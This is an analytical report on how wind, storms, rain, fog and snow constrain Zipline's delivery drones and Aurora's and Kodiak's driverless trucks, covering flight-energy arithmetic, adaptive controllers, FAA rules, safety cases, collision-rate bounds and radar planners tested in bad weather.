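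By July 2026, Zipline had made more than 2.5 million deliveries, a million of them in the previous year, and about 70% of its flights were in the United States (Zipline, 2026). Engadget's *Uber Eats starts drone deliveries in Texas* reports that Uber Eats began using Zipline's drones near Houston in November, and that Uber said they can fly in rain and other bad weather.

Zipline also reports more than 130 million commercial miles without a serious injury. This is a good safety record, but like Waymo's mileage it is weak evidence about rare conditions, and a drone can come down in a storm without hurting anyone. More useful figures would be the share of orders that weather delays and the number of flights that meet a storm the system missed. The new head of weather will be responsible for measuring the effect on uptime, according to the advert, so the company probably tracks delays, but its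 announcements emphasise deliveries and miles.

### Deciding whether the battery is large enough

Wind affects the launch decision even when it is too weak to endanger the drone. Suppose a drone that flies at 30 m/s through the air has to reach a hospital 40 km away. In still air the leg takes about 22 minutes. Against a 10 m/s headwind the drone covers only 20 m of ground per second, so the leg takes 33 minutes. The motors draw about the same power in both cases, so the headwind raises the energy used by half. For a leg of length L, airspeed v and headwind w, the time is:

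t = L/(v − w)

A tailwind on the way back recovers only part of the loss, because the drone spends longer in the headwind than in the tailwind. Suppose the dispatcher expects calm air and gives the drone enough energy for 53 minutes of flight, which covers the 44-minute round trip and a 20% reserve.

| Actual wind | Outbound | Return | Total | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 22 min | 22 min | 44 min | 9 min |
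| 10 m/s headwind out, tailwind back | 33 min | 17 min | 50 min | 3 min |
| 10 m/s headwind out, calm on the way back | 33 min | 22 min | 56 min | 2 min short |
| 10 m/s headwind both ways | 33 min | 33 min | 67 min | 13 min short |

The drone gets home if the wind holds steady, but not if the wind drops after the delivery, because it loses the tailwind it needs for the return. A gust front can also reverse the wind during a flight, so that the drone faces a headwind both ways.

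Forecast errors change flight times more when the headwind is already strong. On 16 January 2026, a laser wind sensor at Plano, near Dallas, measured 30 knots (15.4 m/s) at a height of about 80 m. The best government model had estimated 21 knots (10.8 m/s), according to Zoldi in *Weathering the AAM Revolution*. The 40 km leg would take 46 minutes against a 30-knot headwind, compared with 35 minutes against 21 knots. That 11-minute difference exceeds the whole reserve in the example. If the forecast were for calm air, the same 4.6 m/s error would add only 4 minutes.

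The Plano figures come from Don Berchoff, whose company sells low-altitude weather data and so has an interest in showing that the public models fall short. Berchoff concedes that the models are not usually that far off, but says errors of 5 to 10 knots are common enough to matter. AVweb's *Drone Delivery* reported that Zipline co-founder Keenan Wyrobek told a panel in the industry's early years that winds could be ten times what the company expected.

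A drone that measures the wind can correct a bad forecast in time to turn back. Ten minutes into the example flight, it would be 12 km out instead of the expected 18 km. If it turned back then, the tailwind would bring it home in 5 minutes. A simple rule is to turn back as soon as the remaining energy no longer covers the rest of the trip in the worst wind that is still plausible.

Battery life is less of a worry on a 3-minute flight, but the P2 is still vulnerable to wind. It cruises at 47 mph (21 m/s), so a 10 m/s headwind nearly halves its ground speed. It also hovers for about 75 seconds at each delivery, and hovering takes more power when the drone has to work against the wind to stay in place, as Scientific American explains.

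### The risk of a missed storm

Celenza's slides estimate how often a storm would bring down a drone at Pea Ridge. They assume that 2% of flights would meet a storm, that the system misses 4% of those storms, and that a drone in a storm fails 1.5% of the time:

0.02 × 0.04 × 0.015 = 0.000012, or about 1 flight in 83,000

Zipline has since asked the FAA to allow 400 trips a day from Pea Ridge. The table applies the formula to that number.

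| Storms the system misses | Failures per flight | Average time between failures at 400 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| All (no detection) | 1 in 3,333 | 8 days |
| 4% | 1 in 83,333 | 7 months |
| 1% | 1 in 333,333 | 2.3 years |

Most of the estimated reduction in risk comes from detecting storms, but the inputs are uncertain. The 1.5% failure rate comes from P1 drones in winds of at least 15 m/s, and the P2 has a different design. The formula also treats missed storms as no more dangerous than detected ones. Storms that form suddenly are the hardest to detect, and if they also produce the sharpest gusts, the true risk is higher than the estimate. The slides don't define a flight failure, which could range from a parachute landing to a crash.

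The slides also give a delay rate of 3%. If that is the share of flights held back for storms, about 1.9% of all flights are rightly held back from a storm and 1.1% are held back needlessly, or roughly one delay in three. For a food order, avoiding storms seems worth the needless delays.

Watson recalled that in Rwanda the safest decision was not to launch when a storm was gathering, but that this reasoning had to change when a patient was waiting. Under the stopping rule from the flood example, Zipline could reasonably accept a higher risk of storms when delivering to a hospital than when delivering for a restaurant, because delaying blood does much more harm than delaying a meal. A crash in a suburb is also more likely to hit someone, which strengthens the case for caution with food deliveries.

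### Correcting for wind in flight

A drone's controller has to keep it on its path while the wind pushes it. A basic controller pushes back only after the drone has drifted, in proportion to the distance. If it pushes with 20 N for each metre of drift (an invented value), a steady wind force of 5 N leaves the drone 25 cm off its path. If the controller also estimates the wind's force at 4.5 N and cancels that amount in advance, only 0.5 N remains and the drift falls to 2.5 cm.

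The estimate comes from much the same calculation that Zipline uses to measure wind. The software multiplies the drone's acceleration by its mass, then subtracts gravity and the thrust of the motors to get the force of the air. Acceleration readings are noisy. Averaging them gives a steadier estimate, but it arrives after the gust has moved the drone.

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, used machine learning to shorten this delay. Their controller writes the wind's force as a weighted sum:

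f = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + c₃φ₃ + …

A neural network learned the φ terms before the flight. They describe how the air's force on the drone depends on its speed, tilt and motor commands, and they stay the same in every wind. The weights c depend on the wind, so the controller adjusts them during the flight, using the drone's drift and the error in the last force prediction. Adjusting a few weights takes far less data than relearning the whole relationship, so the drone adapts quickly.

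To train the network, the team flew a 2.6 kg drone for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from calm to 6.1 m/s. A second network predicted the wind speed from the learned patterns, and the training penalised patterns that made the speed easy to predict. This moved everything specific to one wind into the weights.

The tests took place in front of a wall of 1,296 fans at the California Institute of Technology. The drone flew six laps of a figure-eight 2.5 m wide in winds of up to 12.1 m/s, twice the highest speed in the training data. The table gives its average distance from the intended path in centimetres. INDI and L1 are existing methods that estimate the force directly, without learned patterns.

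| Controller | Calm | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind. Its lead over INDI was 37% at 4.2 m/s but only 14% at 12.1 m/s, so the learned patterns helped less in winds far outside the training data. Outdoors, in a breeze of up to 17 km/h (4.7 m/s), its average error was 7.5 cm, about twice the indoor figure for a similar wind. O'Connell and colleagues attribute the larger error to satellite positioning, which is less precise than the cameras that tracked the drone indoors.

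### Flight tests in 2025 and 2026

Later controllers need less preparation. The one in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) learns entirely during the flight, with no training flights beforehand, but it is much less precise than Neural-Fly. In a 240-second outdoor test, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 22 cm, which includes a start about 1.5 m off the path.

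In *Adaptive SINDy* (2026), a palm-sized Crazyflie drone using a learned model of the wind's force stayed in the air through all 15 of its runs in front of four fans, while a standard controller crashed on every attempt. Because the standard controller never finished a run, the comparison doesn't measure how much the learning adds. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) has a more informative design, comparing two controllers that differ only in whether their predictions adapt to the wind. Any difference between them at the tested wind speeds of 0, 3.75 and 5 m/s must therefore come from the adaptation.

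The gains are modest against stronger methods. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation* (2026) reports a typical error of 8.8 cm in wind that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s, compared with 9.4 to 11.0 cm for four other adaptive methods. Wind of 2.5 m/s is only a light breeze, and the Crazyflie in that test weighs about 30 g, while a loaded P2 can weigh nearly a thousand times as much. Neural-Fly's test at 12.1 m/s is the closest of these experiments to a storm, but its fans blew evenly from one side and produced no downdrafts like those of a gust front.

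### Holding a path and deciding not to fly

A controller can only use the thrust the motors can produce. Neural-Fly's drone can produce 2.2 times its weight in thrust. It needs some of that thrust to stay up, which leaves at most about 50 N to resist a sideways wind. The force of the wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a wind that pushes with 15 N at 12 m/s would push with 60 N at 24 m/s. The drone would then drift or sink, even if its controller estimated the force accurately.

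Zipline ran into this limit in Rwanda. Its engineers improved the flight software, made the drones climb faster in downdrafts and planned routes around storms. After these changes, Wyrobek said, only a much bigger aircraft would have coped better, so the company had to find a way to avoid the worst conditions.

Good control can also hide how close a drone is to its limit, because a drone that stays within 9 cm of its path shows little outward sign that its motors are near full power. Its software should therefore monitor how much thrust is left, and turn back or land while there is still a margin. The wind tests described above measured how closely a drone followed a preset path, but none measured this kind of decision.

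### How often the weather permits flight

In *Weather constraints on global drone flyability* (2021), Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues at the University of Calgary estimated how much of the time drones can fly safely. They compared ten years of hourly weather data with manufacturers' limits for two kinds of drone. The common drone can fly between 0 and 40 °C, in winds of up to 10 m/s and without rain. The weather-resistant drone can fly between −20 and 46 °C, in winds of up to 14 m/s and rain of up to 50 mm an hour. The weather-resistant drone's limits are those of Zipline's drone, the only delivery drone for which the team found published figures.

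At the median location worldwide, including the oceans, a common drone could fly for 5.7 hours a day and a weather-resistant one for 20.4. In the 100 most populous cities, the common drone could fly a median of 64.3% of the time and the weather-resistant one 99.5%. On land, rain limited common drones more than wind did. *Implementation of drone based delivery of medical supplies in North-East India* describes a trial in which high wind and drizzle forced a drone to make an emergency landing while flying between a hospital and a health centre.

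Some of the Calgary figures conflict. Another part of the study gives a baseline of 41% for common drones in the same 100 cities, rising to 87% if they could tolerate 1 mm of rain an hour and 15 m/s of wind. *The weather's effects on commercial drones may hinder their widespread use* (Kucharczyk, Hugenholtz and colleagues, 2021), the team's summary for general readers, gives 2% for common drones in Saint Petersburg, but the lowest figure for any city in the study is 29.8%, in Singapore. Both sources show a clear benefit from weatherproofing, though its exact size is uncertain.

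The study leaves out icing, fog, smoke, dust and gusts. Each would reduce the time available for flying, so leaving them out makes the estimates optimistic, not conservative as Kucharczyk and colleagues call them. The weather data also average the wind over squares about 27 km wide, which can hide a gust front. This helps explain how a drone can have an estimated 99.5% flyable weather and still encounter hurricane-force winds every year.

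### What US rules require

Zipline's Arkansas service operates under Part 135, the FAA's rules for small commercial air carriers. When these rules call for a weather report or forecast, section 135.213 requires the operator to get it from the National Weather Service or another approved source. The section does not set a wind speed above which drones must stay on the ground. A 2026 FAA proposal, which Bureauify reprints, would amend the section. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Lets Pilots Use Non-NWS Weather Reports*, the FAA could then approve third-party and model-based sources. This could help a company like Zipline that produces its own forecasts.

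*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that drone deliveries beyond the pilot's sight currently depend on waivers and exemptions from rules written for other kinds of flying. The FAA proposed dedicated rules, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. They were not yet final on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, and a White House office had been reviewing them since July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

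The proposal would require operators to identify and mitigate hazards before a flight, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. They would also have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. In practice, the manufacturer's wind and rain limits would become the legal limits. Gao and colleagues found no test protocols behind such limits, and could not tell whether a stated wind limit applied to steady wind or gusts. A drone with a 14 m/s limit might therefore be legal or illegal to fly in a 12 m/s wind with gusts of 17 m/s, depending on which the manufacturer meant.

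The proposal does address the shortage of weather data. Zoldi reports that it would let the FAA approve weather services for drones, and that only about 3% of US airspace is within five nautical miles of an approved airport weather station. An industry standard, ASTM F3673-24, already covers the accuracy and delay of the data such services provide, but not how much wind a drone can withstand. An operator could therefore compare accurate wind measurements with a limit that nobody has independently tested.

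## Aurora's driverless trucks and the weather they may drive in

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, has hauled freight between Dallas and Houston without human drivers since spring 2025. Aurora (2025) describes this as the first commercial service with heavy self-driving trucks on public roads. The trip takes about four hours, long enough for a storm to form ahead of the truck, while Zipline's drones in Texas fly for about 3 minutes at a time. Aurora at first limited its driverless trucks to daytime and fair weather, then relaxed those limits in stages.

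### How Aurora widened its operating limits

In a February 2026 press release, Aurora (2026) lists four software releases, starting with the one for the launch. The table adds their dates and a further step the company announced in May.

| Date | What the driverless trucks could newly do |
|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | Drive between Dallas and Houston by day |
| July 2025 | Drive at night |
| October 2025 | Drive from Fort Worth to El Paso, with a planned response to dust storms |
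| February 2026 | Drive in rain, fog and heavy wind, and as far as Phoenix |
| Next release, as planned in May 2026 | Drive in more severe rain |

Dust storms are common on parts of the El Paso route and can quickly cut visibility. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) explains that a truck in a dust storm should slow down, then pull over or leave the highway if its sensors lose too much of their view. So the October release tested whether a truck does this properly, while the February release cleared trucks to keep driving in rain, fog and wind.

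The same letter reports that the truck's combined sensors could see through dense dust twice as far as its cameras could. Doubling the range from 50 m to 100 m on a dry road raises the highest safe speed from 45 to 69 mph, according to the stopping-distance formula. The benefit is smaller if the truck needs its cameras for something lidar and radar cannot detect, such as the brake lights of the vehicle ahead.

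Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) promised that the release after February's would cover "more severe rain", so the February software must have had a limit on how heavy the rain could be. The new software that came with Aurora's second-generation trucks in July probably raised that limit. None of these announcements gives a rainfall rate, a visibility distance or a wind speed, so an outsider cannot tell whether "rain" includes a Texas thunderstorm.

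A sensible wind limit would be lower for an empty truck than for a loaded one. A crosswind of 20 m/s (45 mph) pushes on the side of a trailer 16 m long and 2.7 m high with a force of about 10,000 N, assuming a drag coefficient of 1. That is 3% of the weight of a loaded 36-tonne truck and 7% of the weight of an empty 15-tonne one.

### What the 40% figure means

Bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The letter does not define "constrained", which could mean that a truck waited, took another route or travelled with a human operator.

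A truck needs acceptable weather along its whole route, so the figure can be high even in Texas. Suppose a 250-mile route has five stretches, each with a 10% chance of bad weather when the truck arrives. If the chances are independent, weather interferes with 41% of trips (1 − 0.9⁵). On a 1,000-mile route with 20 such stretches, it would interfere with 88%. Neighbouring stretches often have the same weather, so the real difference between the routes is smaller, but a company that wants longer routes still has to accept more kinds of weather.

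If the February release removed three-quarters of the constrained time, the trucks could run 90% of the time instead of 60%, a 50% increase in running time. Aurora called the release a "step-change in potential availability", but there has been no public evidence of a measured gain since.

Mileage is a poor measure of how much weather limits Aurora's trucks. They covered roughly 40,000 driverless miles a month between January and April 2026, and the company's published totals suggest a lower rate over the summer. Aurora cut its driverless fleet early in the year to test new routes and prepare for new trucks, so the lower rate does not mean the weather release failed. The trucks it runs for the carrier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles each per week in the spring. At 60 mph, that is about 67 hours of driving out of the 168 in a week, and the remaining time includes loading, maintenance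 and any waiting for weather.

Aurora also reports that its driverless trucks were on time for 100% of deliveries, which seems to conflict with the 40% figure. Both can be true if the company promised delivery times only after checking the forecast, or gave loads to supervised trucks on bad days. Supervised trucks drove most of its miles. Between the end of January and the end of April 2026, Aurora's trucks covered about 800,000 commercial miles, of which only around 120,000 were driverless. The on-time record is therefore weak evidence of how a driverless truck copes with a storm.

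### From the forecast to the shoulder

The first decision is whether to send the truck at all. In Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023), written two years before the launch, engineer Jim Curry said the company worked with customers to schedule trips for clear conditions. A dispatcher can now send a truck into some rain or fog, but has to consider the weather further ahead. At 60 mph, the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix take nearly 17 hours, and a thunderstorm can form and dissipate in that time. In May 2026 Aurora was adding the ability to reroute trucks during a trip, which makes an early forecast error less serious.

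Once on the road, the truck continually assesses the range and quality of its sensor data. Nozzles clean each sensor with air and washer fluid, which removes water from the lens but not the rain or fog between the truck and a stopped car.

If the data remain too poor for normal driving, the truck slows down, presumably to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see, but Aurora does not publish its rule. Its second-generation lidar has a range of 1 km, which Aurora equates to more than 34 seconds of reaction time at highway speed. That range gives the truck a large margin in clear air, but its speed in fog must depend on how far the lidar reaches in fog, which the 1 km figure does not show.

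In worse conditions, the truck looks for a safe place to stop and alerts Aurora's Command Center, where staff monitor the fleet. It doesn't wait for permission, unlike the Waymo cars that waited for an answer at dark traffic lights. Lockridge (2026) adds in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that the truck can resume its trip by itself when it is able to.

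A truck that needs to stop can get away from fast traffic by taking an exit, but an exit 3 km ahead takes two and a half minutes to reach at 20 m/s (45 mph), and a dust storm can get much thicker in that time. The shoulder is usually closer, but a truck stopped there is within a few metres of drivers who can barely see. The best time to leave the highway is before the sensors' performance has deteriorated much, although this means the truck will sometimes leave when it didn't need to.

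A driverless truck on the shoulder also has nobody to put out warning triangles. Federal rules require a driver to place them around a stopped truck. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has now exempted companies whose trucks can drive themselves without a human on standby, so these companies may use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Aurora said it had shown that the beacons would probably be at least as safe. The Truck Safety Coalition told the agency that an exemption would be "regulatory malpractice", and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers, also objected.

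Fog is the hardest condition for the beacons. A triangle placed behind the truck warns approaching drivers before they can see the truck, but a beacon on the cab is at the far end of the trailer. If fog hides the beacon until a driver is 60 m away, a driver at 65 mph has about two seconds before reaching it. A bright light can be visible from further away than an unlit object, so drivers may see the beacon sooner than that. Tests in fog and dust are needed to find out, and Land Line does not report whether the evidence for the exemption included any.

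### Kodiak's practice, and snow and ice

Kodiak, a rival developer whose trucks also drive in the southern United States, takes a similar approach. CCJ's *AV developers integrate weather for safety, rerouting* reports an interview with Kodiak's chief technology officer, Andreas Wendel, from when the company's trucks still carried safety operators. Kodiak checks the forecast first and uses weather data to reroute its trucks. The trucks slow down for rain, fog, smoke, sand and wind, and stop altogether for snow and ice.

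Wendel said that even if radar can detect vehicles through fog, Kodiak does not want its truck to be the fastest vehicle on the road, because other drivers cannot see it coming. A planner that sets the truck's speed only by how far its sensors can see would not account for this risk. But a truck that slows far more than the traffic around it may be hit from behind.

Forecasts and other trucks' reports leave gaps in the weather data along a route. Scott Mackaro of Vaisala, a company that supplies road weather data, told CCJ that a robotaxi in San Francisco can learn about the weather from a car half a mile ahead. Two trucks on a highway may be 50 or 100 miles apart, with four thunderstorms between them. Mackaro proposed placing about 40 sensors between Houston and Dallas, one every 10 km. Vaisala installs such sensors and would gain from the plan, but the data gaps are real, especially for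 the first truck of the day.

Aurora has announced nothing for snow or ice comparable to its February release. Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025) reported that Aurora described its new hardware as offering "all-weather operation", but a truck whose sensors keep working in snow is not necessarily safe to drive on it. Texas gets occasional snow and sleet, and in spring 2026 Aurora began supervised runs to Oklahoma City, further north.

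Ice is also a problem for a system that slows down mainly when its sensor data gets worse. Curry's post mentions slippery roads as a danger, but it describes the truck slowing in response to the range and quality of its sensor data. On a clear night after rain, the sensors may work well even though the water on a bridge has frozen. Like the haul trucks at Jimblebar, the truck would then need another source of information about grip. Kodiak uses cameras to judge the road surface and sensors from the tyre maker Bridgestone, but a sensor in the tyre can only measure road that the truck has already reached. Mackaro's company therefore also models the road surface, which can freeze hours after the rain has passed.

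For now, Aurora and Kodiak can avoid most ice by choosing southern routes and holding trucks back on a few winter days. That gets harder as they expand. California has begun to permit tests of heavy autonomous trucks, and both companies were among the first approved (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California*). The Teamsters union has sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over the new rules. A truck with a test permit may still not be ready for snow, a regular winter hazard where Interstate 80 crosses the Sierra Nevada. The federal rule on hazardous conditions applies to interstate trucks there, as it does in Texas.

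### How a safety case covers new weather

Aurora decides whether its trucks may drive in a new kind of weather by extending its safety case. The main claim in that case is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and many smaller claims support it. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how staff settle each claim. They define what evidence would be enough before collecting it, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing test. Safety specialists inside the company then assess the evidence, ask for more if needed, and close the claim when the evidence meets the definition.

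A new kind of weather can undermine claims that staff have already closed. Suppose one claim is that a truck will stop in time for a stationary car, and the evidence comes from tests in which the truck detected the car 300 m away. In fog that reduces detection to 100 m, those tests no longer support the claim. Staff would need to show that the truck can detect a car at 100 m, recognises that its range has fallen, slows enough to stop within that distance, and pulls over if the fog thickens.

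The truck's ability to recognise a loss of range may be the hardest of these to prove, because a road hidden by fog can look empty to the software. The software can check for things that should be there, such as road signs on its map, but a large reflective sign is easier to detect than a dark car, so testing whether it registers missing signs would not be enough.

Aurora's safety case also needs evidence that staff produced the test results with enough rigour and independence, which Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* calls process evidence. According to Aurora, a board of senior leaders then decides whether to approve, restrict or postpone the planned operation. Restrictions suit weather well, because the board can allow driving in moderate rain while tests in heavier rain continue. Chief executive Chris Urmson is accountable for the final release decision, which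 also depends on commercial performance and business considerations. The people who judge the safety evidence therefore also have business reasons to want the trucks to drive more hours.

Much of the evidence comes from simulation. Before the launch, engineers tested the software on common, rare and previously unseen situations, including far more of the unusual ones than a truck would meet. They varied details such as speed, distance and lane position. Aurora says it ran more than four million tests before the February release, but does not say how many involved bad weather or how many the software passed.

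Four million tests could come from only 100 scenes. Varying one scene across 20 speeds, 20 distances, 10 lane positions and 10 rainfall rates produces 40,000 tests. These variations help find the point at which the software fails, but they do not cover situations that nobody thought to include.

Aurora also simulated fatal collisions that human drivers had caused on Interstate 45 in Texas, replacing the driver at fault with its own software, and found that none would have happened. This is good evidence that the software avoids some deadly human errors, but a system that never speeds or falls asleep would prevent many crashes in clear weather. Aurora does not separate the crashes that happened in rain or fog.

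In early 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case, a safety firm, to review its safety case. Over three months, the reviewers examined the safety case's whole structure and a sample of claims that they chose themselves. They compared it with federal guidance and industry standards, and found it well structured, in line with good practice and actively maintained. Edge Case's announcement doesn't mention rain or fog, and the sample may not have included any claims about either.

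Urmson sits on Edge Case's board, but the firm says he takes no part in choosing projects and does not review or influence its reports. The review is still stronger evidence than Aurora's own assurance, because the reviewers had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. It would be stronger if they had published which claims they checked and what they found wrong.

Kodiak measures its progress by the share of its safety case that is complete. For long-haul highway driving, that share rose from 84% in February 2026 to 93% at the end of August, and the company plans to launch by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). It already had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. Aurora's safety case was 97% complete at the end of October 2024, six months before its driverless launch. The two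 companies may count differently, but Aurora's timing suggests that the last few claims can take months.

### What 440,000 miles can show

Urmson told investors on a July call (Aurora, 2026) that by the end of June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a human driver and with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". The Aurora Driver is the company's driving system. A simple calculation shows how high the risk of such a collision could still be despite this record.

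Let λ be the true number of collisions per mile. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, no collisions in 440,000 miles gives an upper bound of 3/0.44, or about 6.8 collisions per million miles. A higher rate would have produced at least one collision over that distance more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound.

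| Date | Driverless miles | Collisions attributed to the system | 95% upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 250,000 | 0 | 12.0 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | 0 | 8.1 |
| End of June 2026 | 440,000 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 8 October 2026 | 500,000 | Not stated | 6.0 if still 0 |

Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* quotes the October mileage from a post by Aurora. The article gives no collision count for the new total, so 6.8 is the latest bound based on a stated collision record.

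Aurora's operations do not fit the assumptions well. The company changed its software several times, added night driving and new routes, and moved into worse weather, so the rate is unlikely to have stayed constant. The early miles, driven on one route by day, may have been easier than the later ones. If so, the average would understate the risk in the conditions the trucks face now.

The word "attributed" matters even more, because Aurora decides which collisions its system caused, and the call does not give the total number of collisions. One collision that an independent investigator would blame on the system would raise the bound to 10.8 per million miles, and two would raise it to 14.3.

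Bad weather makes it harder to assign blame for a crash. If a truck pulls onto the shoulder in a dust storm and a car runs into it, the company could reasonably blame the car's driver. But the truck's software decided when and where to stop, and leaving the highway earlier might have prevented the crash. A count of all collisions, with a description of each, would let outsiders judge the truck's decisions as well as its driving. According to Land Line, OOIDA has complained that federal reporting requirements are mostly voluntary and leave the public "in the dark".

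A person also rode in the cab for most of these miles. A couple of weeks after the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in its trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Aurora told Lockridge that the observers did not interact with the truck while it drove itself, so the miles still count as driverless. Aurora's second-generation trucks, built by another manufacturer, have run without anyone behind the wheel since July.

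The record provides the least evidence about safety in bad weather. Aurora cleared the trucks for rain, fog and heavy wind around the time they passed 250,000 miles in January, so only about 190,000 of the 440,000 miles came after that. If 15% of those later miles, or 28,500, were in such weather and had no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate in bad weather would be 105 per million miles, about 15 times the overall bound. Even if the true rate in bad weather were 20 per million, the trucks would have had a 57% chance of finishing those 28,500 miles without a collision.

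Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026, according to Land Line. If each drove 4,000 miles a week, as the Werner trucks do, they would cover 3 million miles in less than four weeks. If none of them caused a collision in that distance, the overall bound would fall to 1 collision per million miles. Showing the same for rain would take 3 million miles in rain, and outsiders could check it only if Aurora published those miles separately.

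## Testing planners on recordings of fog, rain and snow

Unlike Aurora, academic researchers publish how well planners perform in bad weather. They usually use open-loop tests on recordings, which let them run many planners through the same fog or snow without risking a vehicle. *Radar2Plan* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to check whether radar's robustness in bad weather also leads to better planned paths.

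### Planning with a camera, radar or both

The experiment uses two sets of recordings. *DSERT-RoLL* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, which covers urban and suburban driving in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The second, MAN TruckScenes, contains 747 scenes of about 20 seconds each from heavy trucks on motorways and feeder roads and at terminals. Both include 4D radar, which measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and speed towards or away from the vehicle.

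At each test moment, a planner receives the sensor data and the vehicle's recent motion, then proposes a path for the next six seconds. Yao and colleagues compared four planners. The simplest predicts the path point by point. The second, adapted from an existing planner called SparseDrive, represents nearby road users and lanes, then proposes three paths and ranks them. The third chooses from 64 fixed paths that represent the driving in the training data, and the fourth adjusts 64 such paths to the scene before choosing one. All four learn by imitating the recorded drivers. The team trained each planner separately for every combination of camera, radar and lidar, so the radar-only planners were trained without camera data.

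Each path consists of 30 points, 0.2 seconds apart. The path error is the average distance between these points and the vehicle's recorded positions at the same times:

path error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₃₀)/30

If a planner proposes several paths, only its highest-ranked one counts. Suppose a car drove straight ahead at 15 m/s and the planner proposed the same line at 16 m/s. The proposed points would be too far ahead by 0.2 m at the first point, 0.4 m at the second and 6 m at the last, for an average path error of 3.1 m. On a straight road, each 1 m/s of error in speed therefore adds about 3.1 m to the path error.

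The table shows the average path error in metres for each planner.

| Planner | DSERT-RoLL: camera | Radar | Both | TruckScenes: camera | Radar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point by point | 2.71 | 2.55 | 2.57 | 5.54 | 2.10 | 2.26 |
| SparseDrive-style | 2.95 | 2.45 | 2.38 | 5.78 | 1.96 | 2.36 |
| Fixed paths | 3.20 | 2.71 | 3.04 | 5.75 | 2.11 | 2.25 |
| Adjusted paths | 3.06 | 2.51 | 2.86 | 7.03 | 2.18 | 2.26 |

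On DSERT-RoLL, radar alone reduced the overall error by only 0.16 to 0.56 m compared with the camera. The difference was much larger in bad weather. Radar gave a lower error in 19 of the 20 comparisons, which covered four planners in five kinds of bad weather. It reduced the error by 0.43 to 4.72 m in fog and by 6.35 to 15.72 m in heavy snow.

Adding radar to the camera also helped in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but by less, with improvements of 0.40 to 3.89 m in fog and 4.18 to 14.53 m in heavy snow. In seven of the table's eight rows of results, counting each set of recordings separately, radar alone did better than radar and camera together. A planner that receives both has to learn when to ignore the camera, and these planners don't seem to have fully learned this. Some of the differences are as small as 0.02 m, though, and chance could explain these because the team used a single random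 seed.

### Why radar did better

Radar works better in fog and snow, and it also measures the speed of approaching objects, which the planner cannot work out from a single image.

The design of the experiment put the camera at a further disadvantage. Yao and colleagues shrank the images to 288 by 192 pixels. If the camera has a 60° view, a car 100 m ahead is less than five pixels wide at that size. The planners received radar data from two moments but images from only one. The team also let the radar network adapt to the planning task but kept the main image-processing network fixed. A sharper camera with a short history of images might have done better in light rain, but it would not have helped much in a white-out.

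The truck results suggest that weather explains only part of radar's advantage over the camera. Radar outperformed the camera in all 24 comparisons on TruckScenes, by more than 3 m on average, although these cover clear and overcast weather, rain and three kinds of lighting, with no separate group for fog or snow.

Distance measurement alone does not seem to explain radar's advantage, because lidar also measures distance but still had errors of 6.1 to 11.8 m on the truck recordings. Radar's speed measurements are a more likely explanation, since a truck on a motorway has to match the speed of the traffic ahead. Yao and colleagues did not test the radar planners without those measurements, so this remains unconfirmed.

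### Two recordings of heavy snow

In *Beyond the Camera*, Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used the same 58 DSERT-RoLL test sequences to study how well a model can forecast what a vehicle's sensors will record next. They counted 30 sequences in clear weather, nine in fog, six in heavy rain, six in light snow, five in light rain and only two in heavy snow.

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured the contrast of the camera images. None of the 13 heavy-snow clips they tested showed a visible scene, so the camera-only planners had little information in heavy snow except the vehicle's recent motion. The large gain shows that radar is better than a blank camera image, but it is only weak evidence about snow that leaves the road partly visible.

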